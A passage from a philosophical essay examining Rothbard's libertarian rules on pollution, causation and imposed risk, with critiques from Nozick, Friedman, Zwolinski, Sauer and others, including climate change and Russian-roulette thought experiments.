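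This works reasonably well for dirt. If one mill produces two thirds of the soot on a roof and another produces the rest, they can split the cleaning bill. Responsibility for a case of cancer is harder to divide. The rule also fails if the factories' emissions are harmful only in combination, because each owner can truthfully say that his factory alone would have hurt nobody.

Rothbard quoted a writer who complained that it is almost always impossible to prove that emitter A, and not emitter B, did the damage. He replied, "If true, then we must assent uncomplainingly", on the grounds that proof of causation is a basic principle of civilised law. He admitted that if courts applied his rules strictly, plaintiffs in pollution cases "generally will be able to accomplish very little".

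Rothbard would let plaintiffs share the cost of a lawsuit, but only with people who chose to join it and whose claims had enough in common. He rejected class actions, which can bind people who have never heard of the case. Fifty residents of Los Angeles, for example, could not sue on behalf of the whole city. He approved when a California court dismissed a suit against 293 companies on behalf of more than seven million people because the court found the suit unmanageable.

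Rothbard noted that voluntary cooperation can help. After the drug MER/29 was taken off the market in 1962, patients filed about 1,500 lawsuits. Most of their lawyers coordinated through a central committee, and according to Epstein they usually did better than the lawyers who stayed out. But sharing the costs would not raise any patient's probability of causation above 23%.

Rothbard did not allow victims of car exhaust to sue car manufacturers, and suing thousands of drivers over tiny amounts of exhaust would be hopeless. He offered what he called a "partial way out". In a libertarian society, every road would have a private owner, who would be liable for fumes that drifted off it and would therefore have a reason to ban dirty cars.

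Holding the road owner liable is an ingenious way to replace thousands of defendants with one. But the drivers produce the exhaust, so it is hard to see how the owner can be liable if only the people who committed the act are. And someone with a lung disease who lives beside the road would still have to prove that the exhaust caused it.

### Climate change

Climate change combines all these difficulties. Carbon dioxide is invisible, it comes from billions of people, and the damage it does may appear decades later on another continent. Many libertarians have concluded that people should just adapt. Shahar objected in *Justice and Climate Change* (2009) that this assumes nobody has been wronged. A free market may be the best place for a victim of theft to replace his belongings, but libertarians still think the thief should pay. Similarly, if a man killed his neighbour's wheat by blowing hot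 air over it with an enormous heater, the neighbour could reasonably complain, even though a naturally hot summer would have wronged nobody.

Roy Cordato defended the property rights approach in the Mises Institute's *An Austrian Theory of Environmental Economics*. He described pollution as a conflict between people who want to use the same resource in incompatible ways, and proposed resolving it by defining property rights more clearly or enforcing them better. He opposed pollution taxes and tradable permits because a government would have to know the efficient level of emissions in advance. He also said that a tax can leave the original conflict unresolved. In a discussion on MasterResource, a free-market energy blog, he said that libertarians should do "absolutely nothin'" about climate change because any realistic cut in emissions would make little difference.

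Farber (2010) reports in *The Libertarian Case for Controlling Climate Change* that Jonathan Adler, who took part in the same discussion, holds that warming is likely to violate traditional property rights even if it benefits the world as a whole. Rothbard's principles support Adler here. Rothbard denied that one person's costs can be added to another's, so he could not have said that longer summers for some farmers make up for flooded land elsewhere.

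In *The Austrian Paradigm in Environmental Economics* (2014), the economist Edwin Dolan applied Rothbard's six conditions to a similar problem and called the result "a polluter's dream and a victim's nightmare". He imagined a Vermont farmer, Nancy Norman, who blames acid rain from Midwestern power plants for damage to her maple trees. Because the gases are invisible, she must prove actual damage and rule out other causes, such as a fungus. She must then sue each plant separately and show that its emissions contributed. She cannot sue jointly with people whose fisheries or buildings have suffered.

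He overstated one of her difficulties in thinking that older plants would have easements unless her family had owned the farm since before the industrial age. Rothbard asked whether the land was in use before the pollution began, regardless of when the present owner bought it. Easements are an even weaker defence for emitters of carbon dioxide, because people were already using much of the world's land when industrial emissions began. The airport example also assumes that a constant level of noise imposes a constant burden. But carbon dioxide builds up in the atmosphere, so a plant that emits the same amount every year adds to the warming every year.

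Block (2014), in *Comment on Dolan on Austrian Economics and Environmentalism*, replied that Norman should have to prove her case, just as Block would have to if he accused Dolan of stealing his car. He conceded that having to sue each polluter separately was a much more serious problem. In response, he appealed to private roads and to history. He argued that American courts protected people against soot until about 1870, and that if they had continued, factories would have burned cleaner coal and scientists would have become much better at tracing pollution to its source. This may well be true of soot, but tracing a gas to its source does not reveal whose cancer it caused. Knowing which chimney a molecule of carbon dioxide came from would not help either, because the warming depends on the total amount of the gas.

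Block conceded that libertarians would prohibit emissions at gunpoint if they really did cause global warming and fatal diseases, because producing them would be like firing howitzers into the air without considering where the shells might land. This is hard to reconcile with Rothbard's article. Nobody can name the person a shell will hit until it lands, but Rothbard required proof connecting specific invaders with specific victims before a court could act against an invisible emission.

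Dolan preferred emissions trading or pollution fees. He thought either could improve on existing regulation even if it fell well short of the ideal, and that comparing them with imaginary perfect courts was unfair. In *Austrian Environmental Economics Redux*, Dolan (2015) replied to Block that, without institutions designed for mass pollution, strict libertarian ethics leads to all-or-nothing outcomes, which he called "corner solutions". If victims must meet Rothbard's standard of proof, polluters can do almost as they like, but if the law favours victims, a power plant might need the consent of every landowner downwind.

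An article from the Mises Institute applies Rothbard's rules to Mrs. Jones, an elderly woman in Fort Lauderdale whose garden floods at high tide. If the oil company Chevron caused 3.5% of the problem, it should in principle pay for 3.5% of the damage. But the article concludes that she would lose her case today because most climate research relies on statistical correlation, although scientists might be able to prove strict causality in future. This understates the science because, as Shahar noted, the mechanisms by which human activity could be warming the planet are firmly established.

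Mrs. Jones may also have a better case than the article suggests. Rothbard endorsed the rule that people who flood someone's land from separate sources each pay for their own part of the damage. If warming had raised the sea by 20 centimetres, Chevron's 3.5% share would be 7 millimetres. Her garden would probably have flooded without those 7 millimetres, but if thirty farmers had drained their fields onto her land, it might also have flooded without any one farmer's water. A bigger obstacle is Rothbard's view that the owner of a car is responsible for its exhaust and the manufacturer is not. By the same reasoning, Chevron would be liable for the emissions from its own refineries, and its customers for those from the petrol they burned.

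Causation is harder to prove for storms than for rising seas. Shahar pointed out that a warmer climate has a different set of storms, which strike different places, rather than the same storms plus some extra ones. Some people lose houses that would otherwise have survived, and others keep houses they would otherwise have lost. The formula 1 − 1/RR assumes the emission only adds cases, so it fits poorly here. In one sense emissions helped to cause every storm, but so did people flying kites, since even tiny disturbances in the air can change the weather much later.

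Nobody thinks that flying a kite violates the rights of people whom a later storm injures. Shahar suggested that emitting greenhouse gases differs from flying a kite in the risk it creates. A kite is as likely to prevent a storm as to cause one, whereas greenhouse gases make the climate more dangerous overall. On this view, the victims can complain that other people exposed them to a greater risk, though Shahar did not try to prove that they have a right not to be exposed to it.

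## Rothbard's arguments against using force to reduce risk

Rothbard expected people to complain that his rules exposed them to too much danger. If nobody may use force before an overt act, a man must stand by while his neighbour does things that could kill him. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, Rothbard replied that the law can only move risk from one person to another, and that risk is subjective, so nobody can measure it or add it up. In a 1977 reply to Nozick, now available as Mises Daily's *Robert Nozick and the Immaculate Conception of the State*, he had also argued that once people may use force against conduct because it is risky, they have no reason to stop short of despotism. He concluded that each person must bear the risks to his own body and property until somebody commits an overt act, and he called this the proper burden of risk.

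### Moving risk from one person to another

If a town let its residents shoot anyone who looked as though he might attack them, they would be safer from attackers, because they could act early, but in more danger from nervous neighbours. Rothbard's rule makes people wait until an attack begins, which puts them in more danger from attackers, but someone who attacks nobody can be more confident that no frightened stranger will "pounce" on him. Rothbard inferred that the law cannot reduce risk overall, so it needs some other principle for deciding which risks people must accept.

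Rothbard was right that protecting people from one danger often exposes them to another, but the two effects don't necessarily cancel out. Suppose that builders in a city often throw bricks from roofs into dark lanes, killing ten passers-by a year. The city bans the practice, and builders carry their bricks downstairs instead. One builder a year now dies in a fall, and the police wrongly arrest two others. The ban has moved some risk onto builders, but nine fewer people die each year. With different numbers, it might cause more deaths than it prevented. Whether a ban reduces risk overall depends on the facts of the case, and Rothbard tried to settle the question without examining them.

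Some rules make everyone safer. If all drivers keep to the right, each is less likely to have a head-on collision. Rothbard could reply that private road owners would make such rules and that drivers would accept them as a condition of using the road. That may be a good reason to prefer private rules to public ones, but he would still be conceding that a rule can lower one person's risk without raising anyone else's.

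In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the book Rothbard was answering in 1977, Nozick described how a person might weigh the danger of being punished for a crime he didn't commit against the danger of becoming a victim of crime. Stricter safeguards in criminal trials reduce the first danger but increase the second, because they let more criminals go free. To minimize his total danger, he would want the courts to tighten their safeguards only until further tightening would increase the second danger more than it reduced the first. Nozick added that people would disagree about where that point lies, because some mind wrongful punishment more than others do.

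### Whether anyone can measure risk

Rothbard thought that such disagreements made the idea of total risk meaningless. Risk is unique to each individual, he wrote, so nobody can compare one person's risk with another's, and "social risk" makes no more sense than "social cost". In the Mises Daily essay, he allowed an exception for events such as lotteries and roulette spins, which are random, strictly alike and repeated very many times.

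The exception reflects Mises's distinction between two kinds of probability. Class probability applies when people know how often something happens in a class of cases but know nothing about any one case except that it belongs to the class. A fire insurer may know that one house in 500 burns down each year without knowing which one. Case probability applies to a single event, such as an election or the outbreak of a war, when people know some of the causes at work but not all of them. Mises thought that giving such an event a numerical probability was only a figure of speech.

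Rothbard's view that costs are subjective applies to how people feel about a risk, but not to how often the harm occurs. Two people who live below the same dam may feel very differently about the chance that it will burst, and Rothbard could reasonably deny that anyone can add their feelings together. But how often dams of that design burst does not depend on how anyone feels.

Rothbard might answer that dams do not form a proper class because no two are exactly alike. But no two houses are exactly alike either, and he recommended insurance as a way to deal with risk in a free society. He also mentioned hedging, in which speculators take on the risk of a price change, and bonding, in which one person takes on another's risk for a fee. A defender could say that a premium is just a price two parties agree on, and that neither needs to know the true probability. But a company that charged drunk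 and sober drivers the same premium would lose money, because drunk drivers crash more often.

People can also compare risks they cannot measure. A revolver with two bullets is more dangerous than the same revolver with one, even if nobody knows how often the gun misfires.

Rothbard's doubts about measurement are more persuasive when nothing like the event has happened before, as with an AI catastrophe. There are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency, so any probability is a judgement. Forecasters can test their judgement on other one-off events by checking whether about 70% of the things they call 70% likely happen. But a good record on elections is weak evidence that they can judge the chance of a kind of event nobody has seen. This uncertainty does not favour the person who creates the risk, because nobody can show that the chance of disaster is low either.

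Rothbard's two replies are also hard to reconcile. If total risk is a meaningless quantity, it makes no sense to say that the law cannot reduce it or that the law increases it, yet Rothbard said both. Soon after calling risk unmeasurable in 1977, he endorsed a claim by Roy Childs, another libertarian critic of Nozick, that coercive interference with the market's provision for risk "increases risk to society". In 1982 he wrote that forcing one group to guarantee another's income greatly increases the first group's risks.

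Rothbard could have repaired the argument by dropping the claim that law only moves risk around, and saying instead that there is no such thing as a total risk for coercion to lower. This would answer a planner who wanted to minimise risk across society, but not the passer-by in the lane, who complains that the builder is endangering her and doesn't need to add her risk to anyone else's.

Rothbard wrote in the Mises Daily essay that using force against a merely risky activity would still be aggression, even if risk were measurable and Nozick could say exactly how much was too much.

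### The proper burden of risk

Rothbard took from Williamson Evers, a fellow libertarian, the idea that each person bears his own risks, which Evers called the "proper assumption of risk". Rothbard changed the wording in 1982 because lawyers already used "assumption of risk" for dangers that a plaintiff has voluntarily accepted and so cannot sue over, whereas Evers's phrase covers dangers that nobody has agreed to. On this view, each person in a free society lives with the uncertainty surrounding his own body and property and may not force others to reduce it.

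Nozick had worried about a landowner whose enemies buy all the land around his and refuse to let him leave. Rothbard imagined a man so hated that nobody in the world would trade with him or let him onto their property. Rothbard answered that this was the man's own proper risk and that the man "had better find some friends". He said the same of people born too late to claim any unowned land.

These examples involve people who suffer because others refused to deal with them or got there first. The builder, by contrast, is sending bricks towards the place where somebody is walking. Someone could agree that the hated man has no claim on his neighbours and still think that the builder should bear the risk he creates.

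Rothbard could reply that stopping the builder would mean using force against a man who has not touched anyone. If pure risk is not aggression, the non-aggression principle forbids this, and the passer-by must put up with the danger. But the proper burden of risk then follows from the view that pure risk is not aggression, so it cannot be used to support that view. If imposing the risk did violate the passer-by's rights, the same principle would let her stop the builder.

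The voluntary arrangements Rothbard recommended do not remove the problem either. Insurance can pay the passer-by's heirs if a brick kills her, but it does not prevent her death.

### Nozick on risk and compensation

Nozick started from much the same rights as Rothbard but reached a different conclusion about risk. According to Warren's *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026), Nozick became interested in individualist anarchism after a long conversation with Rothbard, and he wrote the first part of his book to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights.

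Nozick imagined people without a government who pay private agencies to protect them. One agency, or an alliance of agencies, becomes dominant in each area. A few independents go on enforcing their own rights, and some of them decide who is guilty by unreliable methods such as reading tea leaves. If the dominant agency may forbid the independents to use these methods on its clients, it comes close to having a state's monopoly on force. He therefore had to explain when people may forbid an activity that might violate their rights.

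He doubted that believers in natural rights could answer by setting a limit on the harm an act can be expected to do. Let p be the probability that an act will harm someone, H the size of the harm, and v the limit. The act would violate that person's rights whenever

p × H ≥ v

Natural-rights theorists hold that stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so v, the expected harm at which an act violates rights, can be no higher than a penny. If death counts as a harm of $10 million, then giving someone a one-in-a-billion chance of dying violates his rights, and driving past a pedestrian might well do that.

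Nozick listed three ways to treat a risky act: forbid it, allow it if the person responsible pays anyone he injures, or allow it if he pays everyone he puts at risk. Full compensation by definition leaves the injured no worse off than before, but Nozick thought paying only them was not always enough, because risky acts can also cause fear.

A man who hears that someone slipped, broke his arm and collected $2,000 may think the victim did rather well. But if a stranger tells him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promises him $2,000 if he does, he will spend the month afraid. If the law allowed assault as long as attackers compensated their victims, people would be afraid even if nobody ever attacked them. Nobody would compensate them for this fear, because it would come from the system as a whole and not from any particular attacker. Nozick noted that not every violation has this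 effect. A man who knows that someone may take his car next month, and will pay him in full for it, would not spend the month afraid.

Fear also helps explain why small risks are hard to regulate. A single act may carry too little risk to alarm anyone, but thousands of such acts together may frighten a whole town. No one person causes an identifiable share of the fear, and banning all the acts would be excessive.

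Nozick's solution was a principle of compensation, under which people who forbid a risky activity to make themselves safer must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages. For example, an epileptic might drive all his life without hurting anyone. Other people may stop him from driving, but since almost everyone else drives, they must make up for what he loses, perhaps by paying for taxis. They owe nothing to a man they stop from playing Russian roulette on strangers, because that ban does not leave him worse off than people normally are. The dominant agency must likewise compensate the independents by offering to protect them, below its usual price if necessary.

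The principle limits what people can forbid, because the people a ban protects will not be willing to pay for it if it is worth less to them than it costs the people it restrains. The appeal to fear is weaker, since people can be calm about a deadly gas and terrified of a harmless one. Nozick saw this difficulty, and wrote that if people who grew up amid random assaults learned to take them calmly, fear would not be a very deep explanation of why such acts are forbidden.

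### Rothbard's reply to Nozick

In the Mises Daily essay, Rothbard replied that compensation never makes an invasion permissible. Someone who breaks into a house and smashes the furniture has violated the owner's rights, even if he always meant to pay. But as Warren points out, Nozick's principle covers only certain cases of risk, in which Nozick thought a ban with compensation violated nobody's rights, so he was not claiming that payment excuses a violation.

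Rothbard also argued that nobody can know how much compensation would be enough, because people can't observe how much someone else values anything. A committed anarchist might be so distressed by the founding of a state that no payment could make up for it. This argument is awkward for Rothbard because he wanted courts to award damages. Barnett, also writing about Nozick, suggested a reply. Damages are meant to repair a wrong as far as possible, and they can be useful without being exact. Nozick needed compensation to do more, because it was supposed to make the ban permissible.

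Rothbard also objected to Nozick's view that people who wanted to be safe did not have to bargain over a price with the person endangering them. Nozick called such an exchange unproductive because buying the person's restraint would leave them no better off than if he had never existed. Rothbard renamed this the "drop dead" principle. He noted that two men courting the same woman would each be better off if the other dropped dead, so by Nozick's reasoning perhaps each could have the other's courtship banned. The example fails because Nozick had said that the question of banning an act arises only if it might violate somebody's rights, and courtship does not.

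Rothbard's best-known argument was that Nozick's view set no limit on using force to reduce risk. He claimed that black teenage males were more likely to commit crimes than any other group in the United States. If risk justifies force, he asked, why not lock them all up until they are older, and "compensate" them with healthy food, playgrounds and lessons in a useful trade? He also returned to Prohibition, adding that drinkers drive more carelessly, and asked why the government should not ban alcohol and give everyone tax-financed grape juice. He thought such schemes could be ruled out only by the principle that nobody may coerce a person who is not directly engaged in an overt act of aggression.

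Nozick had proposed a different principle later in his book. He asked why a country may strike first at an enemy that is about to use a new weapon with a one-in-twenty chance of conquering it, but not at a neighbour that is merely building up its army, even if experts think the build-up is just as likely to end in conquest. He answered that the enemy has nothing left to decide, whereas the neighbour would still have to choose to attack. He concluded that people may not forbid conduct that will do harm only if the person doing it later decides to do wrong.

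This principle rules out locking up the teenagers, because each would first have to decide to commit a crime. Rothbard ridiculed Nozick for suggesting that the authorities could compensate such prisoners by holding them in resorts. Nozick said he was not proposing this, and mentioned resorts only to show what advocates of preventive detention would have to pay for. He thought his view left little or no room for preventive detention. Alcohol is a harder case, since a drunk driver does not decide to have an accident. But a ban on drunk driving would reduce that danger without stopping anyone from drinking at home.

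Rothbard might have meant that people who make one exception tend to make more, whatever principles they profess. Warren sees Nozick's career as an example. In 1989 Nozick called his earlier libertarianism "seriously inadequate" and defended taxes for social programmes that some taxpayers oppose. But the reason he gave was that democratic institutions express what citizens care about together, not that risk had changed his mind. In 2001 he told an interviewer that he had never stopped calling himself a libertarian. Alcohol law is an example against Rothbard, because the United States repealed Prohibition in 1933 and kept its laws against drunk driving.

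### Doubt in Rothbard's own courts

Rothbard accepted this kind of stopping point in his own legal theory. He defended proof beyond a reasonable doubt, quoting the nineteenth-century lawyer Lysander Spooner against taking away people's liberty on "a mere balancing of probabilities". But he admitted that some doubt almost always remains, and he called a standard of "beyond a scintilla of doubt" hopelessly unrealistic.

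If a court convicts 1,000 defendants who are each 98% likely to be guilty, about 20 of them will be innocent. A court that uses Rothbard's standard therefore accepts some chance of coercing people who have attacked nobody. Rothbard rejected convicting at 51%, and he did not think that accepting some doubt would lead courts to lower their threshold step by step until they reached it. If courts can keep to a threshold, it is hard to see why people could not also keep to one when dealing with dangerous conduct.

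Rothbard's best reply would be that a trial concerns a past act. The defendant either committed the crime or did not, even if the court cannot be sure which, whereas a person who might commit a crime next year can still decide not to. This explains why locking up the teenagers is worse than convicting on imperfect evidence. It does not cover the builder, whose next brick could kill someone even if he never decides to hurt anyone.

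Rothbard also changed his mind, or contradicted himself, about unreliable trials. In 1977 he denied that anyone has a right to a trial by the least risky method, because such a right would oblige skilled people to provide one. In 1982 he wrote that trial by ordeal or by tea leaves would flagrantly violate libertarian principles. But if the tea leaves happen to convict a guilty man, nobody has coerced an innocent person. If the trial still violated libertarian principles, the reason must be that the method was so likely to convict the innocent, which is close to what Nozick had said about the independents.

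### Warren's difference in kind

Warren defends Rothbard against the charge that his view differs from Nozick's only in degree. Nozick might say that everyone who acts in self-defence acts on a probability. A robber who points a gun has not yet shot anybody, and the victim who shoots first is guessing what the robber will do.

Warren answers that Nozick went well beyond known risks, because he let the dominant agency forbid procedures that it knew too little about to judge. More fundamentally, he argues that the victim's doubts about whether the gun is real, whether it is loaded, and whether the safety catch is off do not help Nozick. They are doubts about what is happening, and everyone has such doubts about everything. Warren still sees a difference in kind between actions that can be "reasonably judged as initiating boundary crossing" and actions that only make a crossing more likely.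 An armed robber trying to get into a house is an example of the first, and known robbers meeting for pizza are an example of the second, even if such meetings often lead to robberies. Warren holds that people may defend themselves against actions that are aggressive in the ordinary sense of the word, and he refuses to define these by a threshold of probability.

By using the word "reasonably", he already departs somewhat from Rothbard, who held Courvoisier liable for shooting a policeman however reasonable the shopkeeper's mistake was. The word also seems to bring probability back in. Suppose 100 men try to force the back doors of houses at three in the morning. If 95 are burglars and five are residents who have lost their keys, a neighbour can reasonably judge that any one of them is breaking in. If only five are burglars, he cannot. The judgement becomes reasonable at some proportion in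 between, so whether it is reasonable depends on how likely it is to be true.

Warren has a good answer to this. A doctor may be only 90% sure that a patient has measles, but that does not make measles a matter of degree. Similarly, a man at a back door either is or is not a burglar, and probability matters only because the neighbour cannot tell which. This answer preserves a difference in kind wherever there is an unknown fact of this sort.

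There is no such fact in the builder's case. Everyone can agree about what he is doing and what he intends, and still disagree about whether he is starting a boundary crossing. The same is true of a man who forces a stranger to play Russian roulette. Most people would call that aggression when the gun has six chambers and one bullet. Nozick imagined a gun with 100,000 chambers, and with enough chambers the game would be less dangerous to the stranger than an ordinary driver passing through his street. If probability doesn't affect what counts as aggression, it is hard to explain why the game with six chambers should be forbidden and the driving allowed.

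Warren concedes in a footnote that his account does not obviously cover drunk driving or dangerous science experiments. This is a large concession because these are standard examples of pure risk. The drunk driver and the scientist may intend no harm, so there is no question of whether they are secretly attacking someone. Developers who train a powerful AI system they do not fully understand are in much the same position as the scientist.

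Warren could leave such people alone until an injury is imminent, as Rothbard would. If he called their conduct aggressive because it is likely enough to hurt someone, he would be using the kind of threshold he rejects. Nozick's test is whether the harm depends on a further decision to do wrong, and it avoids a threshold in the case of the robbers at the pizzeria. But the builder and a careful driver could each kill someone without any further decision to do wrong. To forbid what the builder does and allow what the driver does, Nozick would have to consider how likely each is to kill someone, or how much people gain from letting each continue.

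## Whether people have a right not to be put at risk

Suppose a man puts one bullet in a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at the head of a friend asleep on his sofa and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty, and he never does it again or tells her. Bowen (2022) discusses nearly the same case in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging* and points out that the woman's life goes exactly as it would have if the man had left her alone. Bowen still thinks, as most people would, that the man violated her rights.

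Rothbard would have trouble agreeing. There was no battery, because nothing touched her, and no assault, because she expected no blow. The man owns the house, so he did not trespass. A bystander could have shot him while he was aiming, because aiming was an overt act, but after the click he owes her nothing. The rifleman who missed his sleeping guest raised a similar problem, but he was trying to kill someone, whereas the man with the revolver may be hoping that it won't fire.

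Critics have used cases like this to argue against strict theories of property in general. If imposing any risk of injury violates people's rights, nobody may drive or fly without the consent of everyone who might get hurt. But if imposing a risk never violates rights, the man did his friend no wrong. A theorist could hold that only some risks violate rights, but would then have to say which, and the rule against starting force doesn't settle that.

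### How critics have put the dilemma

*Locke, Stock, and Peril*, by the philosopher Peter Railton (1985), directs the argument at natural rights theories in Locke's tradition. It argues that these theories are too strict about pollution, because they would forbid much ordinary activity, and may also be too lax about risks that never lead to any damage. Loosening the rights to permit more pollution would not protect the sleeper, so the theories are hard to repair. Railton thought the laxity should especially trouble people who base property rights on Kant's idea of respect for persons. The man with the revolver disrespects his friend just as much if the chamber turns out to be empty.

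David Friedman (1995), a libertarian economist who also wants to do without the state, showed in *The Machinery of Freedom* how hard it is to say which boundary crossings violate rights. Firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's front door plainly does. But if the laser's owner turns the beam down until it is no brighter than a torch, photons still cross the boundary without permission, as they do when anyone strikes a match within sight of a neighbour's land. A post on the blog Consulting by RPM (2015) complained that people who raise such examples against Rothbard overlook how he dealt with radio waves, which was to distinguish trespass from nuisance. That is a fair answer about photons, because a little light does not usually interfere with anyone's use of his land.

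Asking whether an effect interferes with someone's use of her body or property does not help with Friedman's next examples, in which the effect is small only in probability. He imagined a revolver with a thousand chambers, or a million, and one bullet, fired at someone's head. If the bullet fired, it would kill her, so the interference would be complete however many chambers there were. He also imagined taking off in a private plane with a range of a thousand miles. The plane might go off course and crash anywhere in a circle of about 3.1 million square miles, roughly the area of the United States without Alaska and Hawaii. If every chance of injury counts, the pilot needs permission from everyone who lives there.

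Friedman knew that libertarians don't believe this. He objected that once they exempt risks that are not "significant", they can no longer use the principle to settle disputes. Supporters of taxation can say just as plausibly that taxes do no real injury, because people get more in benefits than they pay.

In *Six Reasons Libertarians Should Reject the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013), Zwolinski used Friedman's revolver example against Rothbard's principle. Most people, he wrote, judge a risk by how large and likely the harm is, how important the activity is, and whether a safer alternative is available at a reasonable cost. Under an absolute ban on aggression, none of these considerations matters. He concluded that such a ban must either permit every risk until it causes harm or permit no risk at all. In *The Libertarian Nonaggression Principle* (2016), he defended a more moderate principle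 but held that it could not support libertarianism by itself.

David Sobel's *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012) traced the problem to the strength of self-ownership rights. Sobel imagined a pollutant from cars, lawnmowers and toaster factories that makes people's skin itch once a year. Self-ownership is supposed to explain why nobody may take a person's spare kidney, however much good it would do someone else. If the right not to be made to itch is equally strong, most industry and transport would have to stop. A libertarian can avoid this by giving people weaker protection against trivial intrusions, but then has to consider how much each intrusion matters to the victim. Self-ownership was attractive because it seemed to make such comparisons unnecessary. Sobel also rejected Nozick's suggestion that people may cross a boundary if they compensate the owner.

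Rothbard's rule is close to the first of Zwolinski's two. He allowed people to impose risks on others until there is an overt act or an invasion. This allows people to fly planes, but he still has to explain the case of the sleeper.

### Threats and accidents

In *Defending the Non-Aggression Principle* (2013), the libertarian writer George H. Smith replied to Zwolinski that pointing a revolver at somebody's head is a threat, and that the victim may defend himself at once, whether the gun holds five bullets, one or none. Smith put accidents caused by cars and planes in a different category from deliberate threats.

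This is a good answer if the victim is awake, but the sleeper doesn't know that anyone is pointing a gun at her. George H. Smith might say she was threatened anyway, because he described pointing a gun as something any reasonable person would interpret as a threat, and a reasonable onlooker would see it that way. But if someone can be threatened without knowing it, Rothbard has to change his definition of assault.

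Suppose instead that the man tests a home-made boiler underneath the room where his friend is sleeping. He knows it has a one-in-six chance of exploding and killing her, but he hopes it will hold, and it does. He has threatened nobody, and if she had died, her death would have been an accident. Yet she was in as much danger as she was from the revolver, and she seems to have much the same complaint. *Smith v. Zwolinski Again*, a Bleeding Heart Libertarians post on the exchange, accepted that threats differ from mere risks but pointed out that libertarians still need a theory of which risks are acceptable.

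### Moving out of the way

George H. Smith also said that anyone who dislikes the risk of driving need not drive, and that anyone afraid of falling planes can move somewhere safer. People accept some dangers in return for a cheaper house or a shorter journey. But the Bleeding Heart Libertarians post replied that people have not consented to a risk they would face whatever they did. For example, someone who chooses to live above ground has not thereby agreed to be hit by a falling satellite.

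The reply also fits badly with Rothbard's views about who came first. If a family's house was there before the airport, he would let them sue over the noise. It would be odd if they could stop the noise but had to move away from the danger.

Gerald Sauer's *Imposed Risk Controversies* (1982), published in the same journal issue as Rothbard's article on pollution, raised two more problems. If people had to avoid every danger they could foresee, anyone could demand money by threatening to start a hazardous business next door. And people who wanted protection from large accidents would have to buy rights over a huge area around their homes.

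The sleeper could have spent the night somewhere else, but she had agreed only to sleep on a sofa and had no reason to think her friend would play Russian roulette on her.

### Paying afterwards

A third reply is that strict liability already discourages people from taking excessive risks. Friedman, for all his criticism of libertarian principles, recommended making people pay for the damage they cause. If a flight has probability p of doing damage D, the pilot can expect to pay, on average,

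p × D

and will fly only if the trip is worth more than that to him. With a one-in-a-million chance of doing $10 million of damage, he will fly if the trip is worth more than $10. Nobody has to ask permission, and no official has to decide which flights are worthwhile.

The calculation assumes that the pilot could pay $10 million. Friedman noted that the pilot might not have the money, or might not survive the crash. He suggested that the law might then let potential victims stop the pilot from taking off until he shows that he can pay. This would be a large change to Rothbard's system, because it would allow force against a pilot who had not yet harmed or threatened anyone.

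Sauer called strict liability "cold comfort" to people in danger. He argued that even if the law made everyone carry insurance, money cannot make up for death or serious injury, so people rationally want to stop the worst risks in advance.

Liability does nothing for the sleeper, because the revolver didn't fire and there is no damage to pay for. If compensation were the only remedy, a rich man could play with a million-chamber revolver at an average cost of $10 a game, assuming again that a death costs $10 million. Rothbard also wanted courts to punish killers, and the fear of punishment would deter many players, but a court could punish only those whose guns went off.

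### Leaving it to custom

Mises Wire's *Zwolinski on the NAP* (the non-aggression principle) offers a different defence of Rothbard. On this view, Rothbard never meant that principles alone could settle every boundary. A society's common understanding determines how much smoke counts as harm and how much risk is too much, so a supporter of non-aggression need not permit all risks or forbid them all.

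This appeal to custom gives the right answer about the sleeper, because no existing society tolerates Russian roulette on sleeping guests. People also use custom to settle many practical questions about property, such as how loud a party may be. But Sobel had already pointed out that libertarians can't easily appeal to custom, since the common understanding of property in most societies also allows some taxation to help the poor. A Rothbardian would have to explain why custom should settle questions about risk but not about taxes.

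Custom can also be wrong. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Martin Smith, 2024) cites Shirley Jackson's story *The Lottery*, in which a village kills one of its members, chosen by lot, every year. Smith doubts that a long tradition of playing something like Russian roulette on people would make it much more acceptable.

### A numerical limit

If neither extreme is right, the simplest alternative is to limit how probable an injury may be. Sauer thought that a lifetime risk of serious injury of 1 in 1,000 was plainly too high and that 1 in 100,000 was too small to complain about. The doubtful cases were around 1 in 10,000, which is roughly what a risk of one in a million a year adds up to over a lifetime. He therefore suggested that courts should stop activities that impose a yearly risk of about 1 in 100,000 or more on someone, leave alone those that impose 1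 in 10 million or less, and look for a compromise in between.

Under this rule, a homeowner could object to a tall building next door if it had more than a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of falling on his house in an earthquake, but not to a barbecue with less than a 1 in 100 million chance of burning him. A businessman worried about a neighbour's store of explosives, with a risk of around 1 in a million, might share the cost of a concrete box to keep them in.

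Rothbard could not derive these numbers from self-ownership and first use. Sauer derived them from the respect people owe one another, for their safety and their freedom to get on with their lives. A Rothbardian who accepted the limit would also have to let courts act before an invasion and accept that experts can estimate risks well enough for courts to enforce it.

The limit also has a problem when risks add up. If a man lives near a hundred stores of explosives, each with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing him every year, his total risk is about 1 in 100,000 a year, but under the limit he cannot object to any of them.

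Martin Smith raises another objection. Suppose the law sets the limit at 1 in 500,000, and a man picks a gun at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet, and fires it once at the sleeper. The chance that he kills the sleeper is 1 in 600,000, so he is within the limit. Martin Smith thinks that a bystander could still use force to stop the man, and that the man's pleasure in the game could never justify the risk.

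A related problem concerns large groups. In McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, a man who wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical can dump it in a pond, giving one neighbour a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, or in a river, giving each of a million people a one in a million chance. If the limit lies between these figures, dumping it in the pond violates the neighbour's rights and dumping it in the river violates nobody's. But if the risks are independent, the chance that somebody downstream dies is

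1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

A limit on individual risk therefore favours the option that is much more likely to kill someone.

### Rights that can give way

McCarthy himself holds that people have a right against every risk of harm, however small, but that others may sometimes infringe it. He took the general idea from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A man who suddenly needs a drug to save his life may take a dose from a neighbour who has plenty but is away on holiday. He must pay for it later because the neighbour still had a right to the drug. Whether someone may infringe a right depends on how much good it would do and how heavily it would burden the person who holds the right.

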